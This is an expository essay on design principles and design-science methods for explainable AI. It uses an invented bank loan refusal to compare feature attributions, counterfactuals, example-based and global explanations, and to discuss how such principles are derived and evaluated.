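# Design Principles and Design Theories for Explainable AI Systems

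## What an explainable system has to explain, and to whom

Explainable AI (XAI) covers the methods and systems that give people reasons for an AI model's behaviour or outputs. Much of it serves decision support, in which a model scores a loan application, a medical scan or the readings from a factory sensor, and a person acts on the score. Researchers call a decision-support system an explainable intelligent system if it presents explanations along with its recommendations. Some researchers, mostly in information systems, have tried to write design principles for such systems, which are reusable statements of what to build, for whom, in what context and for what purpose. They use design science research, which means building and evaluating artefacts to learn how to solve a class of problems. Their principles require some knowledge of what the available explanations contain and who reads them.

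### Models that people can follow and models that they cannot

In early decision-support systems, engineers wrote the rules by hand, and a system could justify its advice by displaying the rule it had applied. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) repeats an example from that period in which a system recommends a tax cut, lists the preconditions for one (high inflation and trade deficits) and reports that both are present.

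Machine learning removed this easy route. Developers now train a model on past cases, adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions fit the known outcomes. A large neural network may hold millions of these numbers, and hardly any of them corresponds to a reason a person would give. A credit model of this kind takes in an application and returns, say, 0.55. That figure doesn't show how the model reached it, and a printout of the model's internals wouldn't help the applicant either. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that secrecy can have the same effect, since a company may withhold a formula that anyone could follow. Rudin calls both cases "black boxes".

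The alternative is an inherently interpretable model, whose form the developers restrict so that people can follow the calculation itself. It might be a short list of rules or a small decision tree. For data in tables, *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) recommends generalized additive models, which have the form

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Each input has its own curve (a few terms may combine two inputs), so a loan officer can look up how any level of debt affects the score. The same paper notes that several such models can predict about equally well with quite different curves. Someone therefore has to choose which model people will see.

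How easily a person can follow a model depends on its size as well as its form. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) proposes a strict test, which a model passes only if a person could work through every step from its inputs and parameters to its prediction in a reasonable time. A linear model with thousands of inputs fails this test, as does a very deep decision tree, and either may be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

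Developers who keep a black-box model can add post-hoc explanations, using a separate procedure that examines the trained model and produces reasons for its outputs. Lipton sees an advantage in this approach because it sacrifices no predictive performance. Rudin objects that such explanations lack perfect fidelity, meaning that they do not fully match the model. If an explanation matched the model perfectly, it could replace the model. Since it does not, it must be wrong somewhere, and a user who knows that it agrees with the model 90% of the time cannot tell which 10% of the explanations to disregard.

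An explanation can also reproduce a model's outputs but misdescribe how the model calculates them. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal record and does not use race. Because both inputs correlate with race in the data, a separate explainer could imitate the predictions fairly well with a rule that names race as the reason. A judge who read that rule would wrongly believe that the model uses race. Such an explanation may still be plausible, meaning that it makes sense to its user, and Lipton warns that developers who tune explanations to satisfy people may produce plausible but misleading ones.

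Researchers disagree about how often a black-box model is necessary. Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan (2020), in *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*, take the usual view that simple models perform worse on data with very many variables. Rudin calls the general trade-off between simplicity and performance a myth, at least for tables of meaningful features. On a project to predict electrical grid failures in New York City, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. A three-rule model that used only age and number of past crimes matched COMPAS, a commercial tool that needs more than 130 factors to predict reoffending.

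In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 tabular datasets. When the task was to predict a quantity, a modern kind of additive model and a method that searches for short formulas performed best fairly regularly. For classification tasks, such as deciding whether to refuse a loan, they found no equally predictable ranking. A bank with tabular data therefore has good reason to try an interpretable model first, though it cannot know in advance which one will do best. For images and free text, designers often have to rely on an added explanation instead.

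### One refused loan, explained four ways

An invented case shows what the main kinds of explanation contain. A bank's model estimates the risk that an applicant will fail to repay, and the bank refuses every applicant whose estimated risk is 0.50 or more. One applicant scores 0.55.

A local explanation is an account of why the model gave one particular output. The commonest form is feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the output:

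| Input | Contribution | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Debt | +0.20 | 0.50 |
| Missed payments | +0.10 | 0.60 |
| Income | −0.05 | 0.55 |

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that several existing attribution methods share this additive form, and they introduced SHAP, now one of the most widely used. For the applicant x it reads

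f(x) = φ₀ + Σφᵢ

Here f(x) is the model's output, φ₀ is the baseline (the average prediction, before considering any facts about this applicant), and each φᵢ is the contribution of one input. Lundberg and Lee require the baseline and contributions to add up exactly to the output, as they do here: 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.55.

To calculate the shares, SHAP adds the applicant's inputs one at a time and records how far the expected prediction moves at each step. If inputs interact, the order matters. Suppose that missed payments count for more in people who are deep in debt. Debt might then add 0.16 if it enters before the missed payments and 0.24 if it enters after them. SHAP averages over all possible orders, which gives 0.20. That number is an average of hypothetical comparisons and is not stored in the model.

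A counterfactual explanation is a statement of which change in the inputs would have changed the output. Wachter and colleagues, who brought the idea into this field, give the example of a person whom a lender refuses on an income of £30,000 and would have accepted on £45,000. For the invented applicant, the bank could say that with a smaller debt, one that added only 0.10, the risk would have been 0.45 and the loan would have gone through. (In practice it would name a sum of money.)

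Other counterfactuals can explain the same refusal. Without the 0.10 for missed payments, the risk would again be 0.45, but nobody can go back and make last year's payments on time. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest offering several counterfactuals, chosen partly by what the person can change.

The bank can calculate the counterfactual by subtraction from the table of contributions only if the other contributions stay the same. In the version of the model where debt and missed payments interact, a smaller debt would also shrink the contribution of the missed payments, so the bank would have to run the altered application through the model to find the new score.

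An example-based explanation points to similar cases. The bank might show three earlier borrowers with similar debts and payment records, two of whom defaulted. Lipton compares this to doctors citing case studies to support a treatment. Mohseni and colleagues caution that examples can mislead when the training data include few people of some kinds.

The fourth kind, a global explanation, describes how the model behaves in general. Suppose that across all applications income moves the score most, followed by missed payments and then debt, but for this applicant the order is reversed. Both explanations are correct. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which also uses credit scoring as its example, describes a model that gives income half the weight overall while credit history decides a particular case. If the bank sent the applicant only the global explanation, the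 applicant might look for a better-paid job when debt had caused the rejection.

### Who needs to know what

Mohseni and colleagues sort the audience by expertise into AI experts, data experts and novices. For systems that support decisions about other people, it helps to sort by role instead, because the people affected may never use the system.

Developers need to find out whether the model has learned something it should not have, which mostly requires the global view. Lipton recounts a case in which a pneumonia model predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept them alive. An explanation of the prediction for a single patient might not have revealed the problem.

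Professional users, such as loan officers and clinicians, decide what to do with one recommendation at a time. They need a workable mental model, meaning their own picture of how the system works and when it fails. That picture includes what the system leaves out. According to Rudin, COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is. The court system expects judges to factor that in themselves, and many may not know that they have to. Similarly, when the loan officer hears that the applicant starts a new job next month, the officer needs to know whether the income figure already includes the new salary.

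Researchers study mental models by interviewing users or by asking them to predict the system's outputs and errors. Mohseni and colleagues describe an experiment in which people played a game for money that required them to anticipate a model's failures. The players got worse at this as the data and the model became more complicated.

Wachter and colleagues list three aims for explanations given to people affected by a decision: helping them understand why it was made, giving them grounds to contest it, and showing them what would have to change for a better result. European law has moved some way towards these aims. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The EU's Court of Justice said in the press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) that the customer must be able to understand which personal data were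 used in the assessment and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell the customer to what extent different data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

Standard explanation methods do not obviously meet the duty either. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts a loan scenario much like the invented one, with a refusal threshold of 0.5 and explanations given as attributions, counterfactuals and rules. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information, and the researchers could not say that any one method complied with EU data protection law. Only nine experts completed the questionnaire, so the study is better evidence that these problems can occur than of how common they are.

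Stakeholder roles also overlap. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) cites interviews in which researchers found that stakeholders do not always fall into distinct groups. For example, a loan officer who has to tell an applicant about a refusal needs one explanation to judge the score and another to pass on to the applicant.

### Why having a method does not settle the design

Even if the bank's software can produce all four explanations of the 0.55, the bank still has to decide which ones to put on each screen. There is some direct evidence against showing everything to everyone.

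Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about an application for a higher credit card limit. The participants generally understood what an explanation contained. When they wanted to know something it did not contain, they guessed, and seldom noticed that the information was missing. Four assumed that the sign and size of an input's contribution showed what would happen if that input rose. Seven assumed that whatever changed in a counterfactual must have mattered most to the original score. In the invented case, a person told that the loan would have been approved without the missed payments would, by the same reasoning, conclude that the missed payments were the main cause of the refusal, although debt contributed twice as much.

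A dashboard showing all the explanations side by side did not reliably correct such mistakes. Participants tended to settle on the explanation they found most intuitive and use the others as confirmation. In a follow-up experiment, 158 people saw a feature attribution and then answered questions about what it did and did not show. Those who had only the attribution and a short note got 49.3% right. Those who had first questioned a chatbot that pointed out the attribution's limits got 61.5% right, and this rose to 76.0% when the chatbot also provided a second explanation that covered what the attribution left out. The attribution method was the same throughout, so the difference came from what the designers had added to it.

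The designer also has to choose when to show the explanation. The loan officer could see the contributions together with the score, only on request, or only for applications close to the threshold, as this one is. An officer who sees them at once may never form an independent view of the application, but officers may not bother to look if they have to ask. The formula for f(x) doesn't help the designer decide when to show the contributions, or whether to give the applicant one counterfactual or three.

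Design principles are meant to answer such questions. A principle for the invented bank might require the system to show each refused applicant two or three changes they could make that would have reversed the decision, each checked against the model, so that they can contest the refusal or reapply with better prospects.

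## How design science derives, states and tests a principle

The method behind such principles goes back to Herbert Simon's 1969 book *The Sciences of the Artificial*. Simon distinguished the natural sciences, which explain how things are, from the sciences of design, which deal with how things ought to be to serve a purpose. A psychologist can find out how people read a letter that refuses them a loan. A researcher who wants to say how a bank should write that letter also needs a goal and a reason to think one kind of letter will achieve it better than another.

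*Design Science in Information Systems Research* (Hevner, March and colleagues, 2004) brought design science into the mainstream of its field. Hevner and colleagues distinguish behavioural researchers, who seek true theories that explain or predict what people and organisations do, from design researchers, who seek to make useful artefacts. An artefact may be a working system, a method, a model or a set of terms for describing a problem.

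Design researchers build an artefact, evaluate it, and use the results to improve both the artefact and their understanding of the problem, usually several times over. To count as research, the work must also produce new knowledge that other designers can use. A bank that installs a standard explanation dashboard is doing what Hevner and colleagues call routine design, because it applies existing knowledge to a familiar problem. Researchers working on explainable systems often state the new knowledge they produce as principles.

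### From a problem to a working system

In 1992 Walls, Widmeyer and El Sawy listed what a theory for designing a class of systems should contain. Four of their seven components concern the product: the goals every system in the class must meet (meta-requirements), a general description of systems that would meet them, theories from other fields that support the design (kernel theories), and hypotheses for testing whether the design meets the goals. The other three concern the process of building such a system: a method, kernel theories for the process, and hypotheses for testing it.

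Gregor and Jones (2007), in *The Anatomy of a Design Theory*, extended the list to eight: purpose and scope, constructs (the theory's basic terms), principles of form and function, artefact mutability, testable propositions, justificatory knowledge, principles of implementation, and an example system. Mutability is how far a system can change before the theory stops applying to it. This matters for the invented bank, which will retrain its model periodically and may find that last year's explanations no longer hold.

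A project on the loan case could start with the problem that refused applicants receive a letter with a score of 0.55 and cannot tell what to do about it. The researchers would then restate this as a class of problems, perhaps cases where a model refuses people who may apply again, so that their answer can help more than one bank.

They then look for a kernel theory. One candidate is the idea from psychology that people who ask why something happened usually have in mind another outcome they expected. Gregor and Hevner (2013), in *Positioning and Presenting Design Science Research for Maximum Impact*, count any descriptive theory that informs how an artefact is built as a kernel theory. Their term "justificatory knowledge" is slightly broader and also covers informal knowledge, such as a loan officer's experience of what applicants ask on the telephone.

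The researchers derive a meta-requirement from the problem and the theory, namely that every system of this class must enable refused people to find out what would have led to acceptance. A design principle then prescribes what to build to meet that requirement. A design feature implements the principle in concrete form, such as a box in the refusal letter showing two changes, in pounds, that would have led to acceptance. The researchers build the feature into an instantiation, here a prototype connected to the bank's model, and evaluate it with applicants. If applicants misread the box, the researchers may have to revise the feature, the principle or even their view of the problem.

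None of these steps is a deduction, because the same psychological idea would support one counterfactual or three, and a printed letter or a web page with sliders. Some researchers also build a system first and extract the principles afterwards. Gregor and Hevner describe this as difficult enough to justify keeping a project logbook. A published account that moves neatly from theory to feature may therefore be a reconstruction, which is a reason to judge each step on its merits.

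### Turning "be transparent" into a principle

"Be transparent" is a poor principle because almost any disclosure would satisfy it. The bank could send the applicant a printout of the model's internal numbers and say it had complied.

Gregor, Chandra Kruse and Seidel (2020), in *The Anatomy of a Design Principle*, proposed a schema that makes designers fill in what such a slogan omits. A complete principle names an implementer, an aim, a user, a context, one or more mechanisms, the enactors who carry these out, and a rationale. For the loan case it might read:

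> To enable refused applicants to name a change that would reverse the decision, where a bank decides consumer loans using a score and a fixed threshold, developers should have the lending system search for changes within the applicant's power, check each against the model, and put two or three in the refusal letter after a loan officer reviews them, because people understand a refusal by comparing it with the acceptance they hoped for.

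The schema separates three roles that slogans tend to merge. The implementer builds the system, and the user is the person whose aim the system serves. Enactors are the people or software that do the work the mechanisms require. Here, they are the program, which searches and checks, and the loan officer, who strikes out changes that the applicant's file shows to be impossible.

Designers can also break a mechanism down by treating it as a principle. For example, "search for changes within the applicant's power" could become a principle with a narrower aim and its own mechanisms for deciding which inputs count as changeable. This lets researchers describe a complicated system at several levels without putting everything in one sentence.

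Once the parts are separate, each suggests a different test:

| Part | In the loan principle | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Implementer | Developers of the lending system | Give the text to another bank's developers and see what they build |
| Aim | The applicant can name a change that would reverse the refusal | Ask applicants, then run their answers through the model |
| User | Refused applicants | Compare applicants who differ in education or first language |
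| Context | Consumer loans, a score, a fixed threshold | Repeat the study with business loans |
| Mechanisms | Search, check, put in the letter | Count the suggested changes that really score below 0.50 |
| Enactors | Software and loan officer | Have two officers review the same suggestions and compare their decisions |
| Rationale | People compare the refusal with an acceptance | Give another group the same facts without the comparison |

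Gregor and colleagues distinguish deterministic from probabilistic causation, and both occur in this principle. As long as the model stays the same, whether a given change to the application brings the score below 0.50 is deterministic, and a programmer can check it in seconds. Whether an applicant understands the letter is probabilistic. Suppose 70 of 100 applicants who receive the new letter can name a change that works, compared with 45 of 100 who receive the old one. That would be good evidence that the new letter serves its aim, even though 30 people still failed.

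This result would not yet be evidence for the rationale. To test that, the researchers could send a third group a letter that gives the same figures as a plain lending rule, such as a maximum debt for a given income, without saying how the applicant's own case could have gone differently. If 70 of those applicants also succeeded, the bank could keep its new letter, but the psychological explanation for its success would be in doubt, because the letter may have worked simply by including figures.

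A principle can also fail because its context no longer holds, sometimes in a way nobody had recognised as part of the claim. Hevner and colleagues describe research on distributed databases that ignored network latency, the delay before data arrive, because it made little difference on low-bandwidth networks. On high-bandwidth networks, latency could account for more than 90% of the response time, so later researchers had to extend the earlier design models. Similarly, the advice in the loan principle is only good if the bank still uses the same model and threshold when the applicant returns. A careful designer would include a period, such as six months, in the context, and the bank would have to honour it.

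The schema makes the rationale optional. This is convenient for designers who know from experience that something works but cannot say why. It also lets a principle be complete in form without any justification.

### Why most of this work counts as "nascent" theory

Gregor and Hevner sort the results of design research into three levels. The lowest is the situated implementation, a working system in a particular setting. The next is nascent design theory, which is more general knowledge such as methods, models and design principles. The highest is a well-developed design theory. Knowledge at higher levels is more abstract and more mature, meaning that researchers better understand why a design works and where it stops working.

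Their main example is a 1993 paper by Agrawal, Imielinski and Swami on finding patterns in supermarket purchases. The paper introduced a method for extracting rules of the form "customers who buy this also buy that" and two measures of a rule's strength. If 100 of 1,000 baskets contain bread and 80 of those also contain milk, the rule "bread, therefore milk" has a confidence of 80% (the share of bread baskets that contain milk) and a support of 8% (the share of all baskets that contain both). The three researchers described the algorithm in general terms and tested a working program on a large sales database.

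Gregor and Hevner still classify this as nascent because the paper did not explain why the method worked or under what conditions, nobody yet knew what levels of confidence and support a manager would need for good decisions, and testing had been limited. Other researchers later supplied much of what was missing. Nascent work can still be influential, and the paper had close to 12,000 citations by October 2012.

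Researchers who publish principles for explainable systems usually claim a nascent design theory as well. This follows partly from the classification, which puts design principles at the middle level. The claim also fits the evidence, since a project that ends with one prototype in one domain provides little evidence about where its principles stop working.

Gregor and Hevner also distinguish a full design theory by its kernel theory, which explains why the artefact works, and its testable propositions. Many papers on explainable systems cite a kernel theory, but a theory can inspire a design without explaining why it works, as the imaginary third group of applicants would show. For the loan case, the proposition would have to be that applicants who receive counterfactuals will name a workable change more often than those who receive an equally detailed list of reasons. Researchers would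 then have to test it with different lenders and kinds of applicant.

Researchers are under some pressure to claim more than this. Gregor and Hevner expect readers to value new knowledge more highly the further its discoverers can develop it towards theory, except perhaps when it is an outright invention. But they also caution researchers against forcing results into the form of a design theory where it does not fit. A team with one successful prototype has a professional reason to push its results further towards theory than Gregor and Hevner advise.

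### Choosing an evaluation

Hevner and colleagues group the methods for evaluating an artefact under five headings. In observational methods, researchers study the system in a business, for example by following a bank's loan officers for several months. They use analytical methods to examine the system's structure or performance, and testing to find defects in the software. Experimental methods include controlled experiments and simulations. Descriptive methods consist of an argument from existing research or a detailed scenario that illustrates how the system would help. Hevner and colleagues would restrict these to especially innovative artefacts for which no other evaluation may be feasible.

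The 2016 Framework for Evaluation in Design Science (FEDS) helps researchers plan a series of evaluations over the life of a project. It classifies each evaluation by purpose and setting. A formative evaluation is meant to improve a design that is still changing, while a summative evaluation judges the result. The setting can be artificial, such as a laboratory task with invented loan applications, or naturalistic, with real users doing real work on the real system.

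FEDS describes four routes through these options:

- In a small project with little risk, researchers do a few quick formative checks and move on to a summative evaluation with real users.
- If the main danger is that people will not understand or accept the system, they bring in real users early and finish with a thorough test in practice.
- If the main danger is technical, or real users would cost too much, they begin with artificial evaluations and reach naturalistic ones late. This route also suits a team that must show that the benefit comes from the artefact and not from something else.
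- If the artefact has no human users, or will have none for a long time, artificial evaluation may be sufficient throughout.

Explainable systems do not fit neatly into any one of these routes. Applicants may misunderstand a refusal letter, and this human risk is a reason to involve real applicants early, because they have something to lose. But researchers also need to control everything else in the letter to find out whether the counterfactuals caused the understanding, which is much easier with volunteers and invented loans. However, volunteers may read more patiently than someone who has just lost a house purchase. A convincing programme would need both kinds of study, but most papers have room for only one.

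All these methods evaluate an artefact. A principle has a second audience in the designers who are supposed to apply it elsewhere, and Iivari, Hansen and Haj-Bolouri (2018), in *A Framework for Light Reusability Evaluation of Design Principles*, suggested asking them directly. There are five criteria:

- **Accessibility:** practitioners can understand the principle.
- **Importance:** it addresses a problem that matters in their work.
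- **Novelty and insightfulness:** it tells them something they did not already know.
- **Actability and guidance:** they could realistically carry it out, and it directs them without tying their hands.
- **Effectiveness:** they believe that it would help them in designing such systems.

Three years later, in *A proposal for minimum reusability evaluation of design principles* (2021), the same researchers argued that every paper with principles as its key outcome should include an evaluation of this kind. They observed that design researchers had largely neglected to check whether practitioners could reuse their principles. A team can do the evaluation with a short questionnaire.

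The questionnaire has problems. Nabavian, Parsons and Ogunseye (2025), in *Scale development for measuring design principle Reusability*, ran statistical validity tests on answers to a survey based on the framework and found that many of the constructs overlapped. They suspect what psychologists call jingle and jangle fallacies, in which one name covers two different things or two names cover the same thing. A designer who likes a principle may also give it high marks for everything, in which case five good scores would reflect one favourable opinion and be weaker evidence than they appear. They propose a revised questionnaire with added items, including some on how well a principle aligns with what designers already know.

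Ratings also don't show how designers use a principle. Chandra Kruse, Purao and Seidel had experienced designers think aloud while working with principles that might help them, which comes closer to observing reuse than a questionnaire does.

### From a good prototype to a good principle

Suppose the bank's researchers propose three principles: put counterfactuals in the letter, add a plain summary of how the model works in general, and offer a telephone call with a loan officer. They build all three into a prototype, and applicants who use it understand their refusals better than applicants who get the old letter. The comparison supports the three principles in combination, but the telephone call may account for the whole improvement, and the summary may even have confused people.

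To separate the three effects, including any that appear only in combination, the researchers would need a version of the system for every possible selection of principles. Three principles require 2³ = 8 versions, and six require 2⁶ = 64. Removing one principle at a time from the complete system requires only four versions for three principles and seven for six, including the complete one, but it can make effective principles look useless. If the counterfactuals and the telephone call can each produce the same effect alone, removing only one of them changes nothing.

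The cause of a bad result is just as hard to identify. Applicants see only a feature that implements the principle, and that feature can fail because of small print or clumsy wording even when the principle is sound. The researchers can reduce this doubt by trying several features for the same principle, but they then need even more versions.

Such experiments can be done on a modest scale. Xuan and colleagues added their chatbot and their second explanation in steps, so they could tell roughly how much each contributed. Comparing only the complete system with the bare explanation would have shown just the combined gain.

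Many projects rely on interviews with experts instead. Experts are good at spotting a missing requirement, a feature that would break a bank's rules, or one that nobody would have time to use. But when they say that applicants will understand the letter, they are making a prediction that only applicants can confirm. Expert approval is even weaker evidence if the researchers derived the principles from interviews with similar experts, because the second group may merely share the first group's assumptions.

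Reusability ratings are one step further from the user because they come from designers. Designers could well rate the principle "show each applicant the three inputs that contributed most to the score" highly on all five criteria, since it is clear, inexpensive and easy to carry out. Yet several of the people Xuan and colleagues interviewed misread contributions of this kind. Even the effectiveness criterion records how valuable designers believe the principle is to them, so it could receive a perfect score even if applicants did not understand the explanations.

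Hevner and colleagues answer some of this by pointing out that an artefact may be useful because of a truth that nobody has yet discovered. On this view, designers should not have to wait for a complete explanation, and behavioural researchers can study the finished system later. This is a fair reason to put the bank's prototype into service before anyone knows which part of it helps. But it supports the principles less well, because a second bank that adopts only the counterfactuals is assuming that they are the part that helps, which nobody yet knows.

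Gregor and Hevner add that a proof of concept may be enough for a very novel artefact, and that a team which has put great effort into building something should not have to test it as fully as researchers who study a system made by others. They regard each paper as a contribution to a longer programme in which the theory matures, which is reasonable if somebody does the later tests. The allowance for novelty is narrow. For new solutions to known problems, Gregor and Hevner require convincing evidence of improvement over current solutions. Similarly, Hevner and colleagues accept "proof by construction" as significant research only where there is serious doubt that anyone could build the artefact. Few people now doubt that a system can display counterfactual explanations, so building one that does would not meet this standard.

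Gregor and Hevner seem mistaken, or at least too quick, when they argue that stating results abstractly greatly increases the external validity of research because others can then apply the results in settings that nobody has studied. External validity normally means that a finding holds outside the original study. Rewriting "this bank's applicants" as "people affected by automated decisions" makes the principle applicable to hospitals and job centres, but it provides no evidence that the principle would work there.

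Iivari and colleagues called reusability ratings a minimum, and the case for the ratings is stronger if they are treated that way. A principle that designers cannot understand will help no applicant, so it makes sense to check early, and with little effort, whether they understand it. The ratings mislead only when a paper offers them in place of a test with users. A team that cannot build and test eight versions of its system could still test at least the principle it presents as new, by including one comparison group that receives everything except the counterfactuals.

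## Theories of explanation used to justify the principles

The rationale in a design principle is usually based on a kernel theory, and papers on explainable systems use a fairly small number of these theories. Most of them describe how people explain things to each other or how they take in information. None covers specifics such as refusal letters or SHAP values, so researchers have to derive the design requirements from the theory themselves.

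### What users wanted from expert systems

MYCIN, a 1970s expert system that advised doctors on infections, offered its users a rule trace, which Darlington describes as a record of the rules the system invoked during a consultation. Doctors could also find out why MYCIN was asking a particular question.

Gregor and Benbasat (1999), in *Explanations from intelligent systems*, reviewed the experiments on such explanations. Explanations mattered to users when something looked anomalous, when they wanted to learn, or when they lacked specific knowledge they needed to solve the problem. Users apparently would not consult an explanation that took too much effort to reach. Gregor and Benbasat concluded that explanations should concern the case at hand, and that a system should show them automatically if it can do so unobtrusively, or otherwise put them behind a link.

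This supports the requirement to make explanations easy to reach more strongly than it supports showing them automatically. If loan officers want an explanation mainly when a score surprises them, most of the explanations shown automatically will be unwanted. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, warns that an explanation beside every decision may become less necessary and more distracting as users get to know the system. But if officers have to ask for explanations, they may do so only when they disagree with a score, and so never see the reasons that might show that a score they agree with is wrong. Dhaliwal and Benbasat (1996), in *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-based System Explanations*, listed agreement with the system, user expertise and the types of explanation available among the factors that might influence whether users look for explanations.

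Gregor and Benbasat also use the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument to explain why a justification should persuade people more than a rule trace. In this model, as summarised in IS Theory's *Argumentation theory*, a speaker uses a warrant to get from accepted data to a claim. In the loan case, the claim is that the applicant is a poor risk and the data are the applicant's debts. The warrant might be that people with large debts have little money left over when something goes wrong. A rule trace would show only that the system refused the loan because the score of 0.55 was above the threshold of 0.50, which gives an officer who doubts the rule no reason to accept it.

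Ye and Johnson (1995) provide some early evidence for this in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*. Twenty practising auditors evaluated a system's outputs, and justification changed their attitudes towards the system more than other types of explanation did. But changing auditors' attitudes is a different aim from helping them catch mistakes. Ye and Johnson expect their result to hold in other fields where judgements have serious consequences and are hard to verify, which are also the fields where a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer could do the most damage. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) raises a similar worry, that justification can turn into persuasion. The requirement to include a warrant therefore follows if the bank wants officers to accept the system's advice. If the bank wants them to judge the advice, the requirement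 also depends on the assumption that more persuasive arguments are usually sounder.

Machine learning makes this harder. The expert who wrote a rule by hand presumably had a reason for it, which the system could display. A trained model has found a pattern in past loans and contains no warrant. The +0.20 for debt in the table of contributions is part of the data. If the bank adds a sentence about why debt leads to default, that sentence comes from lending experience. It may be true of borrowers in general and still misdescribe how the model uses debt, so it makes the explanation more plausible but not more faithful to the model.

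A Toulmin-style argument can also present both sides, however. *Argumentation based explanations* describes a framework for recommender systems that presents both critical and supportive information about each recommended item. The bank could likewise show its officers the factors in the applicant's favor.

### Contrast and selection

Miller surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and much of the later work on explainable systems starts from this survey. Designers most readily cite its finding that explanations are contrastive. When people ask why something happened, they want to know why it happened instead of something else. Miller calls the event the fact and the alternative the foil.

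The foil, the alternative the user has in mind, determines which reasons are worth giving. Miller imagines a program that identifies arthropods in photographs. If it labels one a bee, it could mention six legs, five eyes, a stinger and four wings. But a user who wonders why it is not a fly needs only the stinger and the number of wings, because in Miller's simplified table a fly also has six legs and five eyes.

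A system that knows the user's foil should use it, but people rarely state the foil. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, give the example of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who, when asked why he robbed banks, supposedly answered "because that's where the money is". The questioner wanted to know why he robbed anything at all, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places.

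To find out how listeners guess the foil, Besch and Gerstenberg gave 200 people fifteen short stories, each with three possible alternatives. One group read a question such as "Why did Sally open the window?" and chose the alternative they thought the questioner had in mind. Three other groups judged what could happen next, which alternative was closest to what happened, or what could have happened instead. Judgements of what could have happened instead predicted the chosen foils best, with a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what could happen next. Listeners apparently use the event to revise their idea of what the questioner had expected.

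They also gave the task to four language models, which newer models have since overtaken. The most frequent choice of the best model, Llama-3.1-70B, matched people's in twelve of the fifteen stories, while the worst model's matched in only five. A chatbot that answers "why was I refused?" may therefore answer a question the applicant did not ask. The applicant might be comparing the refusal with an acceptance, with an offer of a smaller loan, or with the bank's decision to lend to a colleague on the same salary. A counterfactual that describes what would have led to acceptance addresses only the first of these comparisons.

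Designers can ask users for the foil or try to predict it. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) compares predicted foils with random ones and with ones that users enter themselves. Its hypothesis is that people learn more from predicted foils than from random ones.

Miller's second finding is that people select one or two causes from a possibly endless list when they explain something, and expect others to do the same. Designers conclude that a system should show only a few reasons. However, Miller describes this selection as biased, and the way people explain things is not necessarily a good model for a bank. For example, people who already believe that income decides every loan may prefer an explanation that mentions income.

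An experiment in Miller's survey points towards longer explanations. Kulesza and colleagues varied how correct and how complete a music recommender's explanations were. Users formed the best mental models when explanations were both correct and complete, though these took more effort to understand. Completeness mattered more than correctness. Kulesza and colleagues recommended making explanations correct and complete without overwhelming the user. A refused applicant who wants one useful reason may be better off with a short explanation, while an officer who has to know when the model fails needs a longer one.

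Ahn and Alikhani (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, tested directly whether people prefer contrastive and selective explanations. They had 698 people read about a decision by an AI system and rank six styles of explanation. Overall, participants ranked the complete explanation, which listed all the causes, above every contrastive or selective style on sufficiency, understandability, usefulness and trust. In the loan refusal scenario, however, the most popular styles were a counterfactual and a comparison with an applicant the bank had accepted.

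That gives some support to the bank's letter, although participants ranked explanations of imaginary decisions and did not have to act on them, and less support to citing Miller in favor of contrastive explanations everywhere. Some participants also judged explanations by whether they named a factor the participants already thought important. One wrote "income matters", which would be a poor reason to prefer an explanation if the model had relied mainly on debt.

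### Explanation as conversation

Miller also found that explanations are social. An explainer tries to fill a gap in a particular listener's knowledge, and so has to form some idea of what the listener already knows. In one experiment Miller describes, people explained why a man called George had assaulted someone after a school fight. They chose different causes depending on whether the listener already knew about George or about the circumstances of the fight.

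According to the philosopher Paul Grice, cooperative speakers say only what they believe and have evidence for (quality), say as much as the listener needs and no more (quantity), keep to what is relevant (relation), and are clear, brief and orderly (manner). Miller recommends these rules for explanations on screens as well as in words. For the bank, quality would require the explanation to be faithful to the model, while quantity and relation would mean leaving out inputs that hardly affected the score.

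The best evidence for leaving irrelevant facts out of an explanation comes from experiments by Tetlock and Boettger, which Miller also reports. They told people that a student named David studied either 3 or 31 hours a week and asked them to predict his grades. When they added irrelevant facts about David, the predictions became less extreme in both directions. In a follow-up, Tetlock and colleagues told some participants that the facts were chosen at random, and the effect disappeared. People had evidently assumed that whoever gave them a fact thought it mattered. An applicant whose explanation lists twelve inputs, ten of them trivial, might similarly underestimate the two that mattered.

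This supports the requirement only if readers assume that the speaker is cooperating. Another experiment in Miller's survey suggests that they don't always. Participants trusted an account of a car accident more when it came from a bystander than from the driver. A bank that explains its own refusal is in the driver's position, and applicants may read a short explanation as a sign that it is hiding something.

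The maxims also do not specify how much information a listener needs, which a designer can learn only by seeing what applicants do with the explanation. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) lists Grice's maxims among the criteria researchers use to assess an explanation without involving a user, and notes that others have called this approach "unvalidated guidelines".

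### Fitting the explanation to the task

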